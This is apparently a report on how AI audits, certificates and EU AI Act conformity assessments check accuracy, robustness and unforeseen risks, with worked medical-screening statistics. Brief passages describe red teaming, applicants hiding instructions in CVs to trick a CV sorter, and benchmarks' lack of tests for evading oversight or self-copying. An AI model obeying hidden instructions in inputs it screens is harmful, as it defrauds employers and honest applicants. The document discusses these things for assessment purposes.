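# How Well AI Compliance Mechanisms Check Accuracy, Robustness and Unanticipated Risks

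## What are AI compliance mechanisms, and what should they be able to check?

AI compliance mechanisms are organised procedures for showing that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The familiar kinds are audits, certificates and conformity assessments. Most of them came to AI from older fields. "Assurance", the general name for gathering and judging evidence so that others have good reason to trust or distrust something, began in accountancy, and product certification developed for manufactured goods. Companies and governments now apply these procedures to systems ranging from programs that mark suspicious spots on chest scans to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Buyers rely on these procedures because they can rarely inspect a system themselves, and would often lack the expertise to assess it if they could.

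A hospital setting up lung cancer screening in Germany is such a buyer. German rules from 2024 require computer-assisted detection on every screening scan, so the hospital has to buy software that finds nodules, small spots in the lung, a few of which are cancer. The products on offer carry the CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the European Union. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 of these products and found no peer-reviewed study for six of them. Of the 60 studies on the other ten, four tested the software prospectively (on new patients as they arrived, rather than on stored scans), and none measured patients' health outcomes. No product could detect cystic lesions or growths inside the airways, although two of the four screening guidelines in the comparison include instructions for managing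 both.

An AI product with no published studies may still have clinical evidence behind it, because the EU's current Medical Device Regulation requires makers to supply such evidence to obtain the CE mark. However, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that the public cannot see this evidence. A hospital therefore knows that the evidence was accepted but cannot read it.

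Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software for analysing plaque in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance does not show that two current products would agree with each other or that patients benefit. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, therefore advises hospitals to test the tool again locally, on scans and patients like their own.

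A certificate proves less than a buyer might hope, partly because of how the official terms are defined. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that is stated. The assessment therefore covers only the requirements that someone has written down. Software that overlooks a cystic lesion breaches no requirement if its maker never listed cystic lesions among the things it should find.

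### The main mechanisms

In an impact assessment, assessors try to foresee whom a system might affect and how, usually before anyone uses it. They work through prompts, workshops and discussions. Canada requires government departments to complete a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed such methods in *AI assurance?* (2023) and cautioned that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it.

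In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside regulations or the law. The evidence is mostly records and interviews.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person meets a standard. People associate it mostly with management systems, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. A certificate against it concerns how a company runs its AI work, whereas a product certificate would concern what one product does. Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that a national body vouches for them. UKAS, the British accreditation body, offers accreditation to firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

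Conformity assessment, in its narrower legal sense, is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements, as under the EU AI Act. It can combine testing, inspection and certification.

Performance testing means running the system on cases with known answers and comparing its score with a figure set in advance. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a precisely defined property for every input in a stated range, rather than checking a sample of cases. The proof covers only that property.

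In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke failures, for instance by altering an image until a classifier misreads it or by getting a chatbot to bypass its restrictions. Unlike in a fixed test, each attempt can build on the last. Post-market monitoring systematically gathers evidence once a system is on sale or in use, through complaints, incident reports and checks for declining performance. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real use, but a patient may encounter a failure before it is detected.

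### A spectrum from judgement to proof

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, placed most of these techniques on a spectrum in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Impact assessment is at one end. It relies on expert judgement and suits harms that are uncertain, ambiguous or not yet observable. Formal verification is at the other end and suits properties that people can measure objectively and with high certainty.

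Formal proof and open-ended deliberation cannot replace each other. A proof might establish that a nodule detector's output stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a given amount. It could not establish whether radiologists will look less carefully at the rest of the scan once the software has marked a spot. A workshop with radiologists might well raise that concern, but it would not measure how many nodules are missed. CDEI describes how, when assessors choose the wrong tool, someone promises with certainty that a system will not harm society, or imposes one numerical test of fairness on both marketing and medicine. Assessors can also waste effort on open-ended deliberation when an accepted test exists.

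The line from judgement to proof is useful for sorting subject matter, but some mechanisms are hard to place on it. Certification has no natural position because a certificate may rest on interviews or on laboratory measurements. Red teaming, which is not among the roadmap's nine techniques, would also be hard to place, because searching for failures takes imagination, while each failure found can be a fact that others can reproduce.

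CDEI also warns in the roadmap that a performance test can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were right. According to CDEI, most accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing.

### Five elements, and where AI strains them

CDEI takes its list of what an assurance engagement needs from accountancy. An engagement must have three parties: one responsible for the thing under examination, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who will rely on the result. They need an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. AI systems make each of these requirements harder to meet.

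Several firms often share responsibility, since one company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may deploy the product. CDEI notes that developers and the executives who buy from them each want the other to be accountable.

The subject matter must be identifiable, and assessors must be able to measure it consistently. This is easier for a nodule detector, which has a stated task, than for a general-purpose model, which has no single task and whose maker may alter the model or the surrounding software at any time. Assessors must also decide how much to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole system or company.

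Criteria have been the weakest element. In 2021 CDEI observed that existing AI "audits" lacked commonly accepted standards and so resembled advice. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) repeated the point, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) still found it unclear which standards AI systems and their assessors should meet. Part of the difficulty is that a measurement standard, which sets how to calculate a score, is easier to agree on than a performance standard, which sets how high the score must be. CDEI thought universal agreement on performance standards unlikely because acceptable risk varies so much between uses.

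AI makers may withhold models and data from checkers to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, checkers may not have enough test data. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and the research organisation MITRE, observes that testing can require more data than anyone could feasibly collect, and that small changes in input may produce chaotic changes in output. A good result on one case is therefore weaker evidence about similar cases than engineers are used to.

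Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds.

### Procedures and outcomes

Suppose a maker has a written rule that staff must re-test its nodule detector after every update. An assessor can confirm that the rule exists or, with more work, check the records to confirm that staff followed it. The assessor can also run the updated detector on new scans and count the nodules it misses. Only this third check measures how well the detector performs, but all three may end in a certificate or a favourable report.

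*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for auditing whether management processes exist. This may slightly understate what the standard covers, since process audits in general can also establish whether procedures work effectively. Neither check measures a system's errors, such as the number of nodules it misses. CDEI nevertheless recommended that standards bodies start with processes, citing early sustainability schemes, which certified farming practices because these are easier to observe than a farm's effects on the environment.

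How far good procedure produces good outcomes is a largely unanswered empirical question. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment method that covers both procedure and outcomes. They acknowledge that they do not try to establish a causal link between the two, and rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape later behaviour. They think proper validation would take long studies across many fields. Process checks do have one advantage over a test result, because they bear on the future. Complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless somebody maintains them, as CDEI argues, and a single measurement cannot show that this maintenance will happen.

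"Outcome" can also mean several things. The two radiology surveys grade studies on a six-level scale: technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's diagnosis, effect on treatment, effect on the patient's health, and effect on society. Of the 60 lung studies, 42 measured diagnostic accuracy and one measured the effect on treatment. Outcomes can also differ between testing and use, sometimes by design. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its cars to give false emissions figures during testing.

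### Who assesses, and what the words mean

ISO/IEC classifies assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A first-party assessor is the provider itself or an outside consultant whom the provider hires and controls. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tests software before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

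Other sources define these parties differently. CDEI calls the person who relies on the assessment the second party, even if that person assesses nothing. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which might include a reviewer from another department of the same company. From here on, "third party" means an assessor who neither makes nor buys the system.

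"Audit" and "assurance" are used even less consistently. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for an examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also covers processes and continues throughout the system's life. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for something closer to Kim's "assurance", and they include company-wide governance in its scope. Kapusta and colleagues use "assurance" for the grounds for confidence themselves, so it is something a system has. This report uses "assurance" for the activity of gathering and judging evidence so that others can trust or distrust a system with good reason. An audit is one form of assurance, in which someone examines a system or its maker, at any stage, against requirements set beforehand.

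### Four criteria

Four criteria bear on how much a mechanism can tell the hospital, or anyone else, about the system itself.

The first criterion is whether the mechanism measures accuracy, meaning how well the system performs its intended task. This requires someone to run the system on cases that resemble the intended use, report the errors with a measure suited to the task and an estimate of uncertainty, and compare the result with a level justified in advance. The proportion of correct results is one possible measure, but *ESR Essentials* recommends using several together, including sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real). Confirming that the maker has a testing policy does not meet this criterion, however good the policy is.

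Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to start with a defined claim rather than whatever test is available. The claim should cover the system's boundary, its operating conditions, the disturbances it must withstand, the measures, and the result that counts as a pass. A mechanism measures robustness when assessors test such a claim. For the hospital, an obvious claim to test is that the system still performs acceptably after a change of scanner. Only 15 of the 60 lung studies used scans from more than one manufacturer.

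Whole-system assessment covers the model together with its software, users, organisation and surroundings. Assessors have to observe these parts working together under realistic conditions, so approving each part separately is not enough. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board while security testers look for the usual software weaknesses. Neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move unsafely.

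The last criterion is whether a mechanism finds unanticipated risks, meaning ways of causing harm that nobody had listed at the time of the assessment. This criterion is the hardest to set a pass mark for, because nobody can count the risks that remain unfound. A reasonable minimum is that assessors search beyond the written requirements, have the time and freedom to pursue surprises, and can get new risks added to the list, and that somebody keeps looking after release. An audit in ISO/IEC's sense is poorly suited to this search because its requirements are set in advance. A standard can partly address this by including a general requirement that makers search for unknown hazards. An auditor can then confirm that the search took place, and perhaps that competent people did it, but not that they found the hazards that existed.

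## What do current laws and standards require to be tested?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess certain AI systems before selling them. As in EU product safety law, legislators write "essential requirements" that describe the intended result in general terms, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it meets the requirement.

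Most of the Act's testing duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

In most cases, the provider assesses its own system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, nearly all the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as CV sorting, must go through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and no outside body takes part. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. VDE, a German engineering and certification organisation, explains that their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised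 standards or similar specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor approved by a national authority. AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover goes through the procedures in those laws, many of which involve an outside assessor.

Even a notified body relies largely on documents. It starts by examining the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out. It can require further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

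Providers must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", unless they planned and documented the change in advance. It is not obvious which changes count. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a financial advice chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of documents. The company rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks without altering the model, and the rate of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody reassessed the system. Paul and Nandy argue that such changes do not clearly trigger a new assessment under the Act.

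### An "appropriate level" of accuracy

Article 15 is the part of the Act that deals with accuracy and robustness. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article contains no number and names no metric. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate". (How an assessor should choose between metrics is a question for the next section.)

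The wording on robustness is even looser. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks and names kinds to consider, such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, but it does not state how many attacks a system must withstand or how strong they should be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models.

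The Act does require measurement. Article 9, on risk management, obliges providers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. Providers must therefore set a pass mark before testing, but they choose it themselves. One maker of CV-sorting software might require its product to put forward at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, while a competitor might require only 75%. Both would have defined a threshold in advance, so an authority that objected to the lower figure would have to argue that it was not "appropriate" for hiring.

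A compliance check can also confirm that testing was done without showing how well the system performed. For example, *Article 15*, a guide to showing compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports.

### "Known and reasonably foreseeable" risks

Article 9 also settles which risks a provider has to look for. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which incorporates the amendments of 2026, sets out four steps:

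1. The provider identifies and analyses "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use, and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates other risks that may arise, using data from post-market monitoring.
4. It adopts measures against the risks from the first step.

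A further paragraph narrows the field to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Before a system goes on sale, the provider's duty covers only risks that a reasonable provider could foresee. The third step goes further, because an unforeseen risk that appears in use becomes a known risk at the next review, but by then somebody has already encountered it. It is unclear how hard the provider must look beforehand, because the Act defines reasonably foreseeable *misuse* but not reasonably foreseeable *risk*. A strict authority could decide that a competent search would have found a hazard the provider missed, while a lenient one could accept a short list of risks.

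The risk register for the chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined had 14 entries, but none covered the model's ability to reason through regulatory questions in several steps. The model gained this ability when the company trained it further on expert examples. The original model lacked this ability, so a list of risks based on its profile would have omitted it.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements, and four raters classified each one. Forty requirements concerned processes and 20 concerned documentation. The other 27, or 31%, addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data or people's tendency to over-trust a machine. All 18 requirements in Article 9 concerned processes. Six of the eight in Article 15 addressed such sources of risk, but in highly abstract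 terms. None of the 27 explicitly mentions distribution shift or emergent behaviour, although existing catalogues of AI risks usually include both.

These proportions depend on the raters' judgement. All four were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least often about which requirements were specific to AI. The classification also describes the form of a duty more than how much it covers. Schnitzer and colleagues read Article 9 as deliberately leaving providers to identify risks, so a diligent provider might have to deal with many more risks than the Act names.

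### The standards are mostly unfinished

Harmonised standards were meant to supply the detail missing from the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write them. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

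By October 2026, one of the requested standards had been published. This first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that providers must run, which concerns how a company organises its work. (The Parliament's researchers date its publication to October, but Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, already listed it as published in July.) The standards on accuracy and risk management, which relate more directly to a system's performance and the harm it might do, were still in preparation.

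The committee has also rearranged its work on accuracy and robustness. It originally planned a two-part "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. By July 2026, the Luxembourg overview listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy is now Part 4. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, dates that project to 4 August 2026, just under 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract describes transparency. The Luxembourg overview, which lists only the major projects, shows no part devoted to robustness.

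Part 4 is unlikely to set minimum accuracy levels for particular uses. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, and will not be specific to any sector. A document that covers both CV sorters and surgical robots can describe how providers should measure and report errors, but it could hardly set one tolerable error rate for both.

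The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is further along, and CEN circulated it for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". To identify risks, the provider considers the system's intended purpose, then reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the characteristics of the system that affect risk, and then the hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm. An annex gives examples of hazards, but only for information. The draft uses the Act's definition of misuse, which already covers misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and adds a note that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The process still begins with what the provider can foresee, though later clauses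 cover collecting and reviewing information once the system is on the market.

### Certificates and hiring audits

Outside the AI Act, the certificate AI companies can most readily obtain is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, including the criteria it will use. A certified company has therefore planned its testing and persuaded an auditor that it follows the plan, but the standard does not prescribe any test or score. Paul and Nandy note that it leaves these open deliberately. The certificate also does not give a company the Act's presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide.

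New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, prescribes an exact calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

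This calculation does not measure accuracy. The auditor does not have to check whether the people the tool selected could do the job, or whether it rejected better candidates. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, the best possible result, for every large group. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a poor ratio meets the audit requirement as long as the employer publishes the ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

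Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or has concluded that it does not apply, which is the ambiguity the paper's title refers to.

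The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for Local Law 144. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law shows that legislators can require a precise measurement, but also that precision doesn't help much when the quantity measured is far from what buyers want to know and hardly anyone checks that employers have reported it.

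### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single task on which to declare a level of accuracy. The AI Act has separate rules for these models and places its heaviest duties on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power pose this risk. The Commission points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and has not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Parliament's researchers observe that signing the Code, unlike following a harmonised standard, brings no presumption of conformity.

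In other respects the Code demands more testing than the rules for high-risk systems. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify others. For each systemic risk they must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and emergent properties. The Code therefore explicitly requires signatories to search for things that are not on a list before release, and Article 9 contains no similar duty.

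The Code further requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the company can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or has searched early but found nobody qualified. Much of the rest of the Code concerns how companies are organised. One commitment, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets, is to divide risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance among people within the company.

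Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. The study collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, five that appear regularly in the reports of large AI developers and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. From the Code, it took 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine "propensities", such as a tendency to make things up. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand, the model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect.

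On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up and 31.2% tested unreliable performance (a question could count towards several categories). The capabilities that might lead to a catastrophe hardly featured:

| What the Code lists | Questions, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Persuading, manipulating or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
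| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even the well-covered categories are tested less thoroughly than they appear to be. Most of the questions on fabrication came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the classification treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a fabrication. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. They also report 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation, but they calculated it by adding up questions on fabrication, bias and other components, and only the 642 questions in the table test manipulation itself.

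The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, since exam questions are unlikely to cover self-copying software. The validation adds little support, because a sample of 597 questions would contain few or no examples of such rare categories for the model to recognise. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although skill at software engineering affects whether a model could automate AI research. The six also omit SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their own survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic using. They recognise that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. The study therefore supports the conclusion that a company could not meet the Code by reporting scores on these familiar benchmarks, but it does not show that companies leave the dangerous capabilities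 untested.

American states have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results of these assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer chooses the tests and the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach, and the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, as do the AI Act and the Code.

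### Who sets the pass mark?

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the other schemes leave it to the company under assessment. There are good reasons not to set one in legislation. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that EU product law leaves technical specifications to standards bodies because legislation cannot usefully fix them while the state of the art keeps changing. A figure that was ambitious when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 might be trivial by the time the high-risk rules apply. One figure would not suit every use either, because acceptable risk varies so much, as CDEI pointed out. A figure also means little without a specified test. A CV sorter could score 95% on clear-cut applications and 70% on the borderline ones where recruiters most want help, so a law requiring "90% accuracy" would mostly reward companies for testing on easy cases.

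In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) broadly welcomed the Commission's original proposal, but wanted it to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around assessments that companies carry out themselves. Both problems remain five years later. Legislators left it to the standards bodies to decide what risk is acceptable, and the bodies' draft leaves that decision to the provider. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider then also decides whether it has met its own criteria. The argument for leaving numbers out of the Act is sound, but it does not justify leaving them out of a standard for one particular use, which experts could revise every few years.

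Paul and Nandy propose a partial remedy. They accept that "appropriate" has no official value, and ask the provider to declare one in a form that others can check. Their framework turns the Act's requirements into 43 automatic tests that run whenever a company updates its system. For robustness, the pass mark comes from a formula:

**pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerated loss)**

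The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far below that claim the provider will let performance fall. The floor is a minimum performance level for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The framework records all three figures with their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

Suppose applicants hide instructions in their CVs to trick a CV sorter into ranking them first (the figures are invented, since Paul and Nandy give none). The provider claims that its system resists 95% of such attempts and tolerates a loss of three percentage points. The pass mark is the higher of the floor, which is 90%, and the claim minus the tolerated loss, which is 92%. If the system resists 910 of 1,000 doctored CVs, it scores 91% and fails, because it is above the floor but more than three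 points below the provider's claim.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two commercial systems, the advice chatbot and a generator of marketing text. It found all 12 problems that experts had found in a manual audit, and auditing the chatbot took 18 hours of work instead of 72. The trial was small, and it shows only that the framework did as well as those experts, who may have missed problems. Paul and Nandy warn that a system that passes has been checked only against the criteria that someone has encoded.

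The formula also lets a provider that expects trouble protect itself by claiming a lower baseline. If the same provider had claimed 91%, subtracting the tolerated loss would give 88%, so the 90% floor would become the pass mark and the identical system would pass. The provider would lose some sales if buyers read the documentation. Only the floor limits how much a provider can gain by claiming less, and until a harmonised standard supplies one, the provider also picks the benchmark that the floor comes from.

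## Can an assessment show that a system is accurate enough?

An assessor can count a system's errors on a set of cases with known answers. Deciding whether the result is good enough is harder, and the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" leaves that decision largely to the provider. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision into four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each requires both statistical skill and a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

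Their running example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The makers of one such app advertise 99.8% accuracy.

### Which errors count

Suppose 10,000 people use a melanoma app and 20 of them have the disease. A program that ignores the picture and always answers "no" is right about 9,980 people, or 99.8%, and finds no cancers at all. A working detector might produce these results instead:

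| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Four standard measures come from these counts:

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of people with the disease whom the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone: 9,481 of 9,980, or 95%.
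- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 18 of 517, or 3.5%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of unflagged people who are free of it: 9,481 of 9,483, or 99.98%.

The detector is right about 9,499 people, so its proportion correct is 95%. That is lower than the score of the program that never finds a cancer. Proportion correct gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, and when a disease is this rare, the score depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms.

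One remedy is to choose a number, U, and treat a missed melanoma as being as bad as U false alarms. The program that always answers "no" then has a penalty of 20U, and the detector has a penalty of 2U + 499, so the detector has the lower penalty if U is at least 28. Most people would probably choose a much higher U, since a false alarm usually leads to some worry and an extra appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. But no statistical method can determine U. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the existence of a valid U is itself an ethical assumption, because it implies that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

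Predictive value also depends on who takes the test. If the same detector served a clinic where 2,000 of every 10,000 patients had melanoma, it would flag 1,800 of them along with 400 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would be 82% instead of 3.5%. A buyer who saw only the clinic's figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a member of the public who is flagged has melanoma.

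Most detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses the level above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering this alarm threshold catches more cancers and produces more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity have to be traded against each other. Developers often combine measures into a single figure to make systems easier to compare. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which for the melanoma detector is 92.5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

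**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

For the same detector it is 6.7%. Both figures are standard and correct, but an auditor who received only one would form a very different impression from an auditor who received only the other. A weighted F-score lets developers favour recall or precision, but the weight does not act linearly, and an outsider would struggle to infer the developers' priorities from the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report the measures separately. Somebody still has to balance them when setting a pass mark for each.

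Assessors also have to decide what counts as a case of the disease. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) tested DAIRET, software that screens for eye damage caused by diabetes, on 1,051 patients. Its sensitivity was 59.5% for any damage and 100% for damage serious enough to need a referral. Both figures come from the same software output, and they differ because 160 of the 185 affected patients had only mild disease. The 100% figure is more relevant for deciding whom to send to a specialist, but quoting it in a brochure without the definition would mislead readers.

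### What a test set can support

The test cases should resemble the people on whom the system will be used. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test data. This becomes difficult when there are many characteristics. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients and still contain almost no Black women, so a failure in that group would go unnoticed. The score may also overstate how well the system would do on new patients if pictures of the same patient appear in both the training and test data.

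Even a perfectly representative sample leaves some uncertainty, because a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

If a system gets 95% of 500 test cases right, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so its true accuracy plausibly lies between 93% and 97%. For a subgroup of 25 people with the same score, the margin is about 8.5 points, which puts the upper end of the range above 100%. The approximation is unreliable here, and the assessor should use an exact method. Small subgroups matter legally because the AI Act's documentation rules require providers to report accuracy for specific groups of people.

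Rare conditions make large tests smaller than they look. The melanoma example involves 10,000 people, enough to pin down specificity to within half a point. But sensitivity rests on only the 20 who have cancer, and if the detector finds 18 of them, the exact 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. DAIRET's perfect score came from 25 patients, and its lower limit was 86.3%. (A later section takes up what a record without failures can prove.)

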